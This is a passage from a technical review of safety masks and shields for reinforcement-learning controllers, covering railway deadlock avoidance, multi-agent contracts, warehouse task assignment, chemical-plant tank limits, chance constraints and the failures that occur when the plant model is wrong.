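Planning every train's whole journey can take too long, so many programs plan only the next part and then plan again. *Computationally Efficient Dynamic Traffic Optimization Of Railway Systems* (Vujanic and Hill, 2021) shows how this can cause a deadlock even if every train runs exactly on time. In their example, two trains are about to join a single line on which a third is approaching. The short plan is feasible for the part it covers, but it leaves the trains in positions where they block each other.

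To prevent this, Vujanic and Hill require every plan to end in a *safe state*. In a safe state, every train is at a node, such as a station or passing loop, and every node has at least one free slot. A node with only one slot must therefore be empty.

From a safe state, the trains can always reach any other safe state further along their routes. This can be proved by moving the trains one at a time. Every node in a safe state has a free slot, so the first train can travel to its next stopping place. If that node still has a free slot after the train arrives, the state is safe again and any other train can go next. If the node is now full, at least one train there must still leave, because the node has a free slot in the target state. That train goes next, and this repeats until every train has moved. The proof shows only that a way forward exists, so the real plan can be much more efficient.

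In the passing-bay example, this requirement would rule out a plan that ended with two eastbound vehicles in the bay and a westbound one in E2. The plan would have to continue until the lanes were empty and the bay had a free slot. Two vehicles may still pass each other in the bay, because the requirement applies only to the end of the plan.

Vujanic and Hill's program extends each train's plan until the final state is safe, and later plans may not move the endpoints back. Assuming fixed routes and unlimited room at the destinations, Vujanic and Hill prove that such a plan exists exactly when the trains are not bound for deadlock. They leave delays and imperfect information to later work.

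They tested the method on an artificial network with 27 nodes and up to 30 trains, and on a 69-node model of an ore railway in the Pilbara region of Australia with up to 50 trains. They used 500 random starting positions for each combination of network and number of trains. With 50 trains, solving the whole problem at once usually reached the 120-second time limit. Adding one or five trains at a time was more than 100 times faster in the median, taking about a second or less, and its worst schedules were also closer to the optimum.

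### Recognising a deadlock from the current positions

In some networks, a program can recognise a coming deadlock without searching for a plan. Suppose a lane has two passing bays, X and Y, with a single zone between them. Two eastbound vehicles fill X and two westbound vehicles fill Y. The middle zone is empty, so any of the four can move into it, but the one that does will be unable to enter the full bay ahead and will block the other three.

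A test that checks only each vehicle's next zone would miss this because that zone is empty. *Avoiding Deadlocks via Weak Deadlock Sets* (Oriolo and Russo Russo, 2024) therefore skips empty zones with only one slot. It defines a vehicle's next location as the first one ahead on its route that is its destination, has at least two slots, or is occupied. A *weak deadlock set* is a group of full locations in which every vehicle's next location also belongs to the group. In the example, X and Y form such a set.

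Oriolo and Russo Russo prove that every vehicle can reach its destination if no vehicle is standing in a single-slot zone and there is no weak deadlock set. If the network also has no loops, a weak deadlock set makes deadlock certain. In a network with loops, the vehicles may still be able to escape.

This test runs in polynomial time in the size of the network, but it is inconclusive in most cases where a vehicle is standing in a single-slot zone. A mask could avoid these cases by treating each trip from one bay to the next as a single action and reserving the zones in between. This would simplify the test, but vehicles could not follow each other as closely.

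| Method | What it establishes | Largest tests | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock detection (Luteberget) | whether all trains can still arrive | 70 routes with 5 trains; 800 routes with 2 trains | under 0.2 s; 0.28 s |
| Safe states (Vujanic and Hill) | a plan after which all trains can continue | 69 nodes with 50 trains | median of about 1 s or less for the fastest version |
| Weak deadlock sets (Oriolo and Russo Russo) | whether vehicles standing only at bays and stations can all arrive; exact without loops | proofs only | polynomial; no measured times |

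### Learned train dispatchers

None of these three papers connects its method to a learned dispatcher, although such dispatchers run into deadlocks. In *Solving the single track train scheduling problem via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Agasucci, Grani and Lamorgese, 2020), two learned controllers dispatched four to ten trains on a simulated single-track line with 140 blocks. A mask removed infeasible moves. The method also made a train wait if an oncoming train was heading for the same block and had no parallel track on its way where the two could pass.

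In 100 test cases, the controller that decided for each train from a local view caused five deadlocks, and the one with a view of the whole line caused ten. In a second test, with longer trains and up to twelve of them, they caused 26 and 36. The paper gives the size of this test as 200 cases in some places and 100 in another, so the deadlock rate is unclear. One possible reason for the deadlocks is that a rule about pairs of trains does not cover cases where other trains have already filled the passing track, as in the example with three vehicles.

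A simpler learner in the same test caused only 18 deadlocks because it often stopped trains before they could reach one, but its average delay was more than three times that of the controller with the local view. Judging dispatchers by deadlocks alone would therefore favour one that leaves trains standing.

Much of the research on learned dispatching uses Flatland. *Standardized feature extraction from pairwise conflicts applied to the train rescheduling problem* (2022) describes it as an open-source simulator in which trains move over a grid of track. At each step a train can go forward, turn left, turn right, stop or do nothing, but the track usually permits only a few of these. *Flatland-RL* (2020) describes a mask that removes the moves the track does not permit, along with "do nothing", which is never needed. This is a feasibility mask, so it does not prevent deadlocks.

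Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, trained one controller to decide when each train should enter the network and another to choose its route. When a single controller did both, the many routing decisions obscured the rare decisions to release a train. Their masks prevent a train from leaving early or when it can no longer reach its destination in time, and allow only feasible choices at switches.

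In tests with 7 to 80 trains, the two controllers kept the deadlock rate below 5% and brought nearly twice as many trains to their destinations as the comparison methods. They learnt to delay or cancel trains when the network was crowded, which reduces the risk of deadlock but cannot rule it out. On a real railway, even a rare deadlock could close a line until staff cleared it. A detector like Luteberget's could address the remaining cases, though its published tests with more than two trains are much smaller than these.

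### One mask for each vehicle

In large fleets, each vehicle may have its own controller and mask. Two moves that are each safe alone can then cause a deadlock together, as with the scheduling agents in the four-resource factory. The last row of the passing-bay table is such a case. If each mask has to be safe whatever the other vehicle does, both vehicles must wait forever.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) solves this problem with contracts. A contract gives each vehicle an obligation. For example, the westbound vehicle must yield to the eastbound one, so the eastbound vehicle's mask can allow it to enter.

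The difficulty is to avoid circular reasoning, in which each vehicle is safe only because it assumes the other will behave. Before training, Adalat and colleagues therefore check all the obligations together:

1. The obligations must together imply the safety rule for the whole fleet.
2. In each state, the program looks for a set of permitted actions for each vehicle such that every combination of them keeps all the obligations and leads to a state where such sets exist again.
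3. The program removes states without such sets until nothing changes.
4. It accepts the contract if the starting state remains.

After that, the vehicles can stay safe without communicating, as long as each has enough information to work out its own mask. During training, another program tries the accepted contracts in turn and favours those under which the team earns the most reward. It changes contracts only between episodes, so every episode is safe throughout.

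Adalat and colleagues compare this with two earlier ways of dividing a shield among agents. Melcer and colleagues start from one safe combination of actions and give each agent more choices only while every resulting combination remains safe. This can exclude useful actions that are safe only if the agents coordinate. Brorholt and colleagues put the agents in order and let each rely only on guarantees from earlier agents, whereas a contract lets agents rely on each other.

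One test used a Flatland network of 7 × 3 cells, in which two trains met on a single track and neither was ever allowed to be in a deadlock. The program examined 4,097 combinations of obligations and accepted 337. In this and the two other test environments where ordinary separate masks were possible, contracts increased the reward and brought it close to that of a central controller with a shield. The test did apply a deadlock mask to a learned dispatcher, but with only two trains that never broke down and episodes of at most 12 steps.

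In another test with two simulated warehouse robots, an empty robot was not allowed to stay in front of one carrying a requested shelf in the queue. Ordinary separate masks could not enforce this rule because, in some positions, the empty robot had no action that was safe against everything the loaded robot might do, so its mask could block every action. With contracts, the program found 16 acceptable combinations of obligations out of 1,369.

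Learned controllers can also handle deadlocks without such a guarantee. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) compared them with rule-based methods in simulated warehouses and production sites. The learned controllers did better in complex, crowded layouts, especially when they trained with shared information but acted separately. In simpler layouts, or where robots had plenty of room, the rules remained competitive and needed less computation. Learning therefore helps most in crowded layouts, where a mask also has the most deadlocks to prevent.

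### Choosing a vehicle for each task

Many warehouse problems involve deciding who should do what, such as which robot fetches which order or which truck takes which load. *Action-Evolution Petri Nets* (Lo Bianco, Dijkman and colleagues, 2023) introduces a type of coloured timed net for such problems. The net's transitions are either *actions*, which the controller chooses, or *evolutions*, such as the arrival of an order, which happen by themselves. This distinction resembles the one between controllable and uncontrollable transitions.

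The net alternates between two phases. In the evolution phase, it fires every event that is due. In the action phase, the controller chooses which tokens to combine, for example robot 3 and order 17, until no further assignment is possible. Then the clock moves on. To let the controller keep a robot free for a better order, the modeller therefore has to add a "wait" transition.

Each transition can also carry a reward, so the net contains everything a learner needs. Software generates the training environment and the mask from the net, so the modeller doesn't have to translate it by hand, the way Sachweh and colleagues did for their traffic junction.

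Lo Bianco and colleagues tested the approach on three very small problems, training for a million steps on each. The table shows the average total reward over 100 time steps.

| Problem | Random choices | Trained controller | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two workers, two types of task | 186.9 | 199.9 | 200 |
| Packing three items into two bins | 186.7 | 200.0 | 200 |
| Picking orders on a 2 × 2 grid | 6.0 | 96.8 | 98 |

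Random choices earned 93% of the maximum in the first two problems, so the controller had little to learn. In the third, every order appeared in the same corner, so the controller only had to go there and keep picking. The results show that the automatic translation works, but not how well the method would perform in a real warehouse.

The original version also describes each state by a fixed-length list, with one number for each type of token in each place. This is awkward if orders can have many weights or destinations. *A Universal Approach to Feature Representation in Dynamic Task Assignment Problems* (2025) replaces the list with a graph of possible assignments, which can grow and shrink with the number of tasks and vehicles.

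The packing problem shows what such a mask can and cannot do. At each step, items of weight 1, 2 and 2 arrive, and the bins have capacities of 2 and 3. A condition on the "assign" transition allows an item into a bin only if

capacity − current weight ≥ weight of the item

The mask prevents overloading, but it still allows the controller to put the item of weight 1 into the smaller bin. The larger bin then has room for only one of the two items of weight 2, and the other fits nowhere. The bins end up one half and two thirds full, although putting the item of weight 1 into the larger bin would have made it possible to fill both. The controller therefore has to learn how to use the capacity well.

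### Stock levels and orders

Most of the difficulty in inventory control is of this second kind. Suppose a store has room for 100 units of a product, with 60 in stock and 25 on order. The controller may order at most 15 more. A Petri net could represent the free space with tokens, but a single subtraction gives the same mask.

Deciding how much of the permitted quantity to order is harder. Larger orders raise storage costs and smaller ones increase the risk of running out, but neither is forbidden, so the trade-off belongs in the reward. A safety mask can't rule out empty shelves, because customer demand is uncontrollable and could exceed any stock the store has room for. A manager might accept running out on one day in fifty, but the backward search for safe markings can't express that target because it doesn't account for probabilities.

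A Petri net is useful when products compete for the same space and have to leave together. Suppose a storeroom holds ten pallets, and a workshop needs one pallet of frames and one of motors for each batch. If the controller fills the room with frames, no motors can come in, so the workshop cannot use the frames and the room stays full. This deadlock can occur even if every order is within the capacity limit. Limiting frames and motors to nine pallets each, counting both those in the room and those on order, prevents it.

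## What changes when the plant is continuous, as in chemical processing?

A storeroom holds a whole number of pallets, so a program can list every possible state, but the level in a tank can take any value and keeps changing between decisions. A mask for a chemical plant therefore has to account for how far levels, temperatures and pressures can move before the controller can act again. The order of the steps is still discrete, and a Petri net handles it the same way as in a factory.

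### Steps and quantities

Many chemical plants work in batches, and each batch follows a *recipe*. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, give a simple one for filling and emptying a tank:

1. Start the feed pump at a rate of Θ₁.
2. Wait until the level reaches Θ₂.
3. Stop the pump and wait for a time of Θ₃.
4. Open the outlet valve to a percentage of Θ₄.
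5. Wait until the level falls below Θ₅.

In a Petri net, "filling", "holding" and "emptying" become places. "Start pump" and "open outlet" are controllable transitions, while "level has reached Θ₂" fires when a sensor detects it. An extra place with a single token can act as a valve interlock that prevents the pump from running while the outlet is open. Shared vessels can deadlock just as shared machines do, for example when a reactor and a storage tank each hold a batch that must go to the other. A control place also prevents this kind of deadlock.

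A basic Petri net does not show how fast a tank fills. A modeller could use one token per litre, but tokens move only when a transition fires. The tank's level depends on the flow and the elapsed time. Engineers therefore use a *hybrid model*, which combines discrete steps with equations for the quantities that change during each step.

### How full may the tank be when the valve opens?

The 100-litre hot water tank from Alshiekh and colleagues is a small hybrid system. Its inflow is 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, its outflow is always 0 to 1 litre per second, and each new valve setting must be held for three seconds.

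If the controller opens the valve at level L, the level three seconds later is at least L + 3 × (1 − 1) = L and at most L + 3 × (2 − 0) = L + 6. This range is the *reachable set*, the set of all states the plant may be in at that time. Opening is safe if the whole range fits in the tank, so L can be at most 94 litres. By the same reasoning, closing is safe at 3 litres or more. Alshiekh and colleagues use limits of 93 and 4, which are one litre stricter, because they count in whole litres and do not let the tank become completely full or empty.

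Suppose the supply pressure is higher than the modeller assumed, and the true inflow can reach 2.5 litres per second. Opening the valve at 94 litres can then end at 94 + 3 × 2.5 = 101.5 litres. The correct limit is 92.5 litres, so "open" is a wrongly allowed action between 92.5 and 94 litres. From 93 litres, for example, the tank overflows only if the inflow exceeds the outflow by more than 2.33 litres per second on average for three seconds, so a long series of tests could miss the error.

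The usual protection is a safety margin. If q is the highest inflow the designer wants to allow for, and e is the largest error of the level sensor, the mask should permit opening only when the measured level is at most

100 − 3q − e

With q = 2.5 and e = 0.5, the limit is 92 litres. If the inflow never exceeds 2 and the sensor is exact, the mask needlessly blocks "open" between 92 and 94 litres. The effect is small in this tank, because the controller only has to wait for at most 2 more litres to flow out. It grows with the length of time the controller must keep its choice. If the valve had to keep its setting for 30 seconds, raising q from 2 to 2.5 would lower the limit from 40 litres to 25.

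Too large a margin can leave no safe action. With the three-second rule and an assumed inflow of 34 litres per second, the limit would be below zero, so the mask would never allow the valve to open and the tank would run dry.

### Cutting the level into cells

We can calculate the limits for one tank by hand, but for a more complicated plant a program has to find them with the backward search, which needs a finite number of states. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides the continuous states into equal boxes, called cells, and treats each cell as a single state. An action can lead from cell C to cell C′ if it can take some point in C to some point in C′. The shield permits the action in C only if every cell it can lead to is safe, so if the action can lead to an unsafe cell from even one point in C, the shield blocks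 it everywhere in C.

The size of the cells therefore affects how much the shield permits. Here are the limits that the method gives for the tank when the program moves forward one second at a time:

| Cell width (litres) | Number of cells | Opening permitted | Closing permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | below 94 | from 3 |
| 5 | 20 | below 85 | from 15 |
| 10 | 10 | below 70 | from 30 |
| 25 | 4 | below 25 | from 75 |
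| 33⅓ | 3 | never | never |

The limits worsen quickly because the rounding error builds up. In one second the level can rise by 2 litres, which may take it into the next cell. The program must then treat every level in that cell as possible, including the top. With 10-litre cells, it allows for a rise of three cells in three seconds, or 30 litres, when the true maximum is 6 litres. With only three cells, it finds no safe action at any level. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Uppaal Coshy*, report the same effect in their shield-building tool, where a coarser grid gave a stricter shield or none.

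Smaller cells solve this problem, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of quantities. If each of k quantities has m divisions, there are mᵏ cells. With 100 divisions each, a level alone requires 100 cells, and a level, a temperature and a pressure together require a million. Brandner and Lucia's main example, a polymerisation reactor, has ten state variables and would require 10²⁰. Halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by 2ᵏ, so each halving adds more cells than the one before.

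A shield often permits the same actions in neighbouring cells, and Uppaal Coshy merges these cells into larger boxes. In its main test problem, where a controller has to hit a bouncing ball often enough to keep it moving, merging reduced the shield from 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 boxes. For a water tank, it reduced the shield from 168 cells to 24 boxes. The smaller shield permits exactly the same actions and fits more easily on a small industrial computer. But Uppaal Coshy has to compute the full grid before merging any cells, so this saves memory but not computing time.

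A better choice of coordinates can reduce both the number of cells and the computing time. The first grid for the ball used height and speed, and the calculation took 218 seconds. Brorholt and colleagues then replaced height with mechanical energy, which stays constant while the ball is in the air. The new grid needed only 1,300 cells, and the calculation took 5 seconds. A designer may also leave out quantities that do not affect safety, such as running costs, but leaving out one that does can make the shield unsafe.

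### Simulation in place of proof

To build the shield, the program has to compute which cells each action can lead to. For the tank this takes simple arithmetic, but for general nonlinear equations no algorithm can always give the exact answer. One solution is to overestimate the reachable set, so that it includes every possible outcome and perhaps some impossible ones. The resulting shield is safe if the model is correct, but it may also block some safe actions.

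Brorholt and colleagues instead simulate the plant from a few evenly spaced points in each cell and record where it ends up. For the bouncing ball, with 3.6 million cells, the rigorous calculation took 41 hours, while simulation from 16 points per cell took 19 minutes. The two shields largely agreed, and the rigorous one was slightly stricter.

Simulation can miss an outcome that occurs only between the chosen points. On a coarser grid with four points per cell, the shield let the ball stop in at least one test run. With 16 points or more, the researchers found no failures. These errors often do no harm because using cells overestimates what can happen while simulation underestimates it, but nobody has proved that the two effects always cancel out.

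The test case closest to process control was an industrial oil pump that must keep the volume in a storage vessel between two limits. Consumption follows a 20-second pattern with random variations, and once the pump is off it must stay off for two seconds. The most thorough version of this shield used 1.1 million cells and took over five hours to compute. Brorholt and colleagues tested it with a controller that chose at random among the permitted actions, which is a harder test than using a trained controller that mostly behaves sensibly. They observed no violations, so with 99% confidence at least 99.9995% of runs are safe.

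The test results are still consistent with up to five failures in a million runs. Each run lasted two minutes, and a pump that operates continuously goes through about 263,000 two-minute periods a year, so the test cannot rule out roughly one failure a year. It gives no reason to expect one, but a proof would have ruled it out, at least within the model.

The same study also compared shields that were active during training with shields added afterwards. In a simulation where a car had to follow another closely, the cost was 6,912 with the shield active during training and 11,371 with the shield added afterwards. Optimising the choice of replacement actions for the shield added afterwards reduced its cost only to 10,768.

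### A separate shield for each unit

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of quantities, so several small shields take far less computation than one large one. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) applied this approach to a simulated chemical plant with ten production units. They used the method described earlier for vehicles, in which each agent relies only on guarantees from agents before it in a fixed order.

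Each unit has a storage tank that must hold less than 50 litres. Material passes from unit to unit until it reaches two consumers, and the two units that supply them must never run dry. The flow in each open connection varies at random between 2.15 and 3.15 litres per second. Every half second, a unit can open or close each of its three inlets, but it cannot stop others from drawing on its tank.

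Preventing overflow takes the same calculation as for the hot water tank. With all three inlets open, a unit can gain up to 3 × 3.15 × 0.5 = 4.7 litres before its next decision, so it has to close at least one of them when the level is above about 45.3 litres. The unit's shield can enforce this using only the unit's own level.

Running dry is harder to prevent. Unit 9 has one outside supplier, which cannot always cover the consumer's demand, so the unit also needs material from other units. A shield for unit 9 alone therefore cannot guarantee a supply. Brorholt and colleagues require every unit to keep some material in its tank. Units 1 to 3 can meet this requirement independently because they buy all their material from outside. Units 4 and 5 may then rely on units 1 to 3, and later units on earlier ones, so the guarantees are never circular.

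A single shield for the whole plant was infeasible because, even with 50 divisions per tank, it would have about 10¹⁷ combinations of levels. The separate shields took less than a second to compute, partly because units with the same number of outgoing connections could share a design. The units do not have to communicate during operation.

The order also helped with training. Once every unit is sure to have material, only consumers' demand affects the units at the end of the line, so the researchers trained unit 10 first and worked backwards. The lowest cost with this approach was 172, compared with 292 for a single shielded controller running all the units and 291 for a standard multi-agent method without a shield.

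The designer still has to find suitable guarantees by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art". Because the shields rely on these guarantees, an error in one unit's model can also affect other units. If a supplier delivers less than 2.15 litres per second to unit 1, that unit may run dry, and the shields further down the line then rely on a false assumption even though their own models are correct.

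### Masks for flows and temperatures

So far, the tank's valve has been either open or closed. Suppose instead that the controller can choose any inflow from 0 to 10 litres per second and change it every second. When the tank holds 96 litres, the safe inflows are those from 0 to 4 litres per second. The mask therefore has to restrict the inflow to a range instead of marking each action in a list "yes" or "no".

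Krasowski and colleagues proposed mapping the controller's whole range onto the safe part, but only for box-shaped safe sets. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to other convex sets, which are shapes without dents or holes, and compared three kinds of mask.

The *ray mask* draws a line from the centre c of the safe set through the proposed action a, and shortens the distance along it:

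a′ = c + (d_safe / d_all) × (a − c)

Here d_safe and d_all are the distances from c, along that line, to the edge of the safe set and to the edge of the full range. In the example, c is 2, so a proposed flow of 5 becomes 2 + (2/8) × 3 = 2.75, and a proposed flow of 10 becomes 4. Different proposals always give different flows, so this mask avoids the action aliasing that projection causes.

With the *generator mask*, the network's output directly specifies a position inside the safe set. The network outputs one or more numbers g between −1 and 1, and the mask computes a′ = c + Gg, where the matrix G describes the shape of the set. In the example, G is 2, so g = 0.5 gives a flow of 3. The mask works for zonotopes, a family of symmetrical shapes that includes rectangles and regular hexagons.

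The *distributional mask* is closest to a discrete mask. The network outputs a probability distribution over all flows, and the mask sets the density outside the safe set to zero and scales up the rest. For example, if the safe set is 0 to 4 and the network outputs a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 2, 30% of the probability lies in the safe set, so the mask multiplies the density there by about 3.3.

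The shape of the safe set matters when the limit on one quantity depends on another. If two pipes feed the tank and their combined flow may not exceed 4, the safe combinations form a triangle. A mask that can handle only boxes, with a separate fixed range for each pipe, might limit each pipe to 2, which excludes half of the safe combinations. The ray mask can use the whole triangle because it is convex.

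Stolz and colleagues tested the masks on four simulated control tasks, none of them a process plant. The methods' results differed most for a two-legged walking robot with a limit on its total power, where only about 8% of the possible actions were permitted. The robot's average return was 1,942 with the ray mask, 1,444 with the generator mask, and 235 when forbidden actions were replaced with random permitted ones. Without protection, it was about 1, because each violation ended the episode. But in two quadrotor tasks, random replacement did about as well as the masks.

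The masks also differed in computing time. On the walking robot, training took 1.6 times as long with the generator mask as with no mask, 2.7 times as long with the ray mask, and about 170 times as long with the distributional mask, which draws each action by a long random walk through the safe set. The researchers therefore left the distributional mask out of that test.

The distributional mask had a second weakness, similar to the careless implementation of discrete masks described earlier. Its scaling factor depends on the network's output, but Stolz and colleagues treated it as a constant when they calculated the gradient. In the tank example, suppose the controller tries a flow of 3 and the result is good. The simplified gradient for the mean is (3 − 5)/2² = −0.5, which lowers the mean. But the average flow under the mask is only 2.79, so 3 is above average and the mean should rise.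 The correct gradient is (3 − 2.79)/2², or about +0.05.

Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025) correct this in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*. When the safe set is a box and the network chooses each quantity independently, the scaling factor has an exact formula. For other convex sets, they estimate it from the largest box that fits inside the set and the smallest that fits around it. They also draw actions from the ordinary distribution first, and start the slow random walk only if several attempts in a row fall outside the safe set. The corrected method performed significantly better on three test problems. It can also handle safe sets with gaps, as when a stirrer may run slowly or fast but not at the speeds in between that make the vessel vibrate.

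All these masks need someone to supply the safe set for every state, which Stolz and colleagues say can be a major challenge in practice. For the tank, the range from 0 to 4 can be calculated from the level and the capacity. But if the sensor shows 96 litres when the tank holds 97, the mask permits a flow of 4 and the tank can overflow.

### Accepting a small risk

The limits so far cover the worst case within fixed bounds. Some disturbances have no firm upper bound, and others are so rare that covering them fully would cost too much. Engineers can instead use a *chance constraint*, which limits the probability of a violation:

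P(xₜ ∈ X) ≥ 1 − δ

Here xₜ is the state at time t, X is the set of acceptable states, and δ is the accepted risk. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, point out that constrained reinforcement learning usually limits only averages, which they consider insufficient for most engineering systems. For example, a tank with an acceptable average level can still overflow once a week.

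It also matters whether the risk limit applies to each step or to the whole batch. If the risk is 1% at each of 100 independent steps, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2021) therefore limits the risk for the whole batch.

*Constraint tightening* means training the controller with stricter limits than the real ones to allow for prediction errors. Suppose a model predicts the level in a 100-litre tank with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1.5 litres. To keep the risk of overflow at or below 1%, the predicted level has to stay at least 2.33 × 1.5 = 3.5 litres below the top, at 96.5 litres or less. If the true standard deviation is 3 litres, the risk at that limit is 12%, so the margin depends on an accurate estimate of the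 uncertainty.

Mowbray and colleagues obtain this estimate by fitting a Gaussian process to plant data. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a standard deviation with every prediction. The standard deviation is larger where data are scarce, so the limits are stricter there. The method also penalises the controller for entering such regions, and an automatic search adjusts how much to tighten each limit. In simulated case studies, the controller kept the risk within the chosen bound even though its model differed from the simulated plant. Unlike a mask, tightening works only through training, and nothing checks the controller's actions afterwards.

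### Giving the learned controller less to decide

Another way to reduce the risk is to leave the moment-to-moment control to conventional methods. Most chemical plants use PID controllers, which adjust a valve or heater in proportion to the current error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing. In Brandner and Lucia's method, the learned controller chooses the numbers in a recipe, such as Θ₁ to Θ₅ for the tank, and the settings of the PID controllers. It never operates a valve, and the order of the steps stays fixed.

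They tested this on the simulated polymerisation reactor, which must convert 99% of its raw material without breaking limits on temperature and other quantities. The recipe has three phases and 14 adjustable numbers. The learned controller chooses each number when the recipe reaches that point, so it can respond to the state of the batch. An operator can also read the recipe and see what the plant will do next, which is hardly possible with a network that outputs valve positions.

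In 50 simulated batches, the learned recipes broke no limits and were on average more than an hour faster than a fixed recipe that Brandner and Lucia had tuned by hand. They also trained 288 controllers to operate the reactor directly. Only 58 finished all 50 batches within the five-hour limit, and the safest broke a limit in 1.54% of all states and was slower than the fixed recipe.

The recipe method offers no guarantee, because it only penalises violations during training. After fifty batches without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as about one batch in 17, at 95% confidence. Experts can restrict each number to a range they consider safe, but a combination of numbers within those ranges could still be unsafe. A Petri net could add a guarantee about the order of the steps, and a shield could check the numbers. For the tank, the shield would have to keep Θ₂ low enough that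 the pump can stop before the tank overflows.

*Model predictive control* can enforce limits more directly. At each step, the program uses a model of the plant to find the best series of actions for the next few minutes within all the limits. It carries out the first action, measures the plant again and repeats the calculation. In Brandner and Lucia's comparison, a predictive controller with an exact model and a 15-minute horizon produced the fastest batches. But models of many real plants are inaccurate, or too complex for the program to solve in time.

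Bloor and colleagues describe a system in which a learned controller sets economic targets, such as how much to produce while electricity is cheap, and a predictive controller works out how to reach them within the limits. A poor target then costs money but should not endanger the plant, as long as the predictive controller's model is good enough. Safety depends on the model here as much as it does with a mask.

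### Learned controllers in real plants

Nearly all the results in this section come from simulations, and Brandner and Lucia leave tests on a real plant to future work. Companies have already used at least one learned controller on a real plant. In March 2022, the Japanese control-systems company Yokogawa and the chemicals company JSR announced that a controller trained by reinforcement learning had run a distillation column for 35 days in a row. ENEOS Materials, which took over the plant, adopted the controller for regular use in 2023.

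Process plants normally also have an independent safety system that shuts equipment down when a measurement crosses a limit, so a learned controller is rarely the only protection. The controller handled the weather, raw materials and disturbances it met during the 35 days. This is little evidence of how it would handle a fault that occurs once in several years, and a shield has to rely on its model for that kind of event.

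## What goes wrong when the model has the wrong structure, state or timing?

A mask's guarantee is conditional. If the marking is correct, and if everything the real plant can do is also something the model can do, the plant never reaches a forbidden state. The reasoning is short. Let W be the set of markings that the backward search leaves as safe. The mask permits an action only if every marking that can follow it in the model lies in W, so

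what can really follow ⊆ what can follow in the model ⊆ W

Uncontrollable transitions cannot lead out of W either, because the search has removed every marking where one could fire and leave W. A plant that starts in W therefore stays there.

The program ensures the second inclusion. The first is an assumption about the plant, which no calculation on the model alone can confirm. If the model contains an outcome that never occurs in the plant, the first inclusion still holds, and at worst the mask blocks a safe action. If the model lacks an outcome that can occur, that outcome may lie outside W, and the mask permits the action anyway. The model must also include the outcomes of failed commands. For example, if a valve can stick when told to close, the model needs the outcome "still open".

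*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) proves this for rules that only require the controller to avoid certain states. (One sentence in the paper states the condition backwards, but the definition behind the theorem is clear.) Wrong probabilities don't harm such a shield, but shields that accept some risk need the probabilities relevant to safety, as *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

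Deadlock is a harder case. A mask against deadlock relies on the jobs having a way out, but if the model contains a transition that the real system lacks, that way out may not exist. For rules that also require the controller to be able to reach a goal, Carr and colleagues therefore assume that the model has exactly the same transitions as the real environment.

### A machine out of service

In the four-resource factory, line 1 runs through R1, then R2 or R3, then R4, and line 2 runs through R4, R3 and R1. If R2 is out of service while a line 1 job is in R1 and a line 2 job is in R3, neither job can move until someone repairs R2. The line 1 job needs R2 or R3, and the line 2 job needs R1. Both control places permit this marking. The first limits "line 1 in R3" and "line 2 in R4" to one job in total, and they hold none. The second limits its four places to three jobs in total, and they hold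 two.

He and colleagues represent a breakdown by removing the token from the machine's resource place, here "R2 idle", and returning it after the repair. A feasibility mask then correctly blocks every move into R2. The control places do not adapt, because they were calculated on the assumption that R2 works.

With one job per line and R2 missing from the start, the factory has 19 reachable markings. Two are deadlocks: the one above, with job 1 in R1 and job 2 in R3, and the old one, with job 1 in R3 and job 2 in R4. A third marking, with job 1 in R1, job 2 in R4 and R3 empty, leads to one of these deadlocks whichever job moves into R3. The original mask excludes only the old deadlock. To exclude the other two markings, it also needs a rule that job 1 may not be in R1 while job 2 is in R3 or R4.

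The designer can apply this rule only after R2 fails, or all the time. Waiting for the failure excludes no safe markings while R2 works. But if R2 fails when job 1 is in R1 and job 2 is already in R4, the rule comes too late and both jobs have to wait for the repair. Applying it all the time prevents this but excludes two of the 25 markings that are safe when all four machines work.

Adding "R2 breaks down" and "R2 is repaired" to the net is not enough to produce the rule. The backward search accepts any series of transitions that leads to finished work, even one that includes the repair, so it would keep the deadlocked markings. The designer also has to require that every job outside the broken machine can finish without the repair.

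Bagheri and colleagues design supervisors for this kind of failure. They call a marking robust if the lines that do not need the unreliable resource can keep running after it fails. Their program prepares a version of the net for each number of broken units and switches versions when a unit fails or returns from repair. In their example, three lines share several resources, including an unreliable one with two units. With both units working, the net has 23 reachable markings and no deadlock. Losing one unit leaves 19 markings and makes a deadlock possible, which the program prevents with control places. Losing both leaves seven markings, and the program stops admitting jobs to the two lines that need the resource.

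Bagheri and colleagues' method assumes that only one type of resource is unreliable and that it fails only while idle. Real machines also break while working, with a half-finished part inside. Bagheri and colleagues say that a failure in a non-robust marking ends in deadlock, so they design their controller to act only on failures in robust markings.

### Behaviour the model leaves out

With R2 broken, the plant can do less than the model allows, but a plant can also do more. *On tolerance of discrete systems with respect to transition perturbations* (Meira-Góes, Kang and colleagues, 2021) treats such errors as transitions missing from the model. In its example, a drone has to gather information around a building without meeting a guard drone, and the model assumes that the guard always flies clockwise. One controller keeps the drone mostly at a single location off the guard's route, while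 another follows two steps behind the guard. Both are provably safe in the model, but if the guard turns round, only the first controller remains safe.

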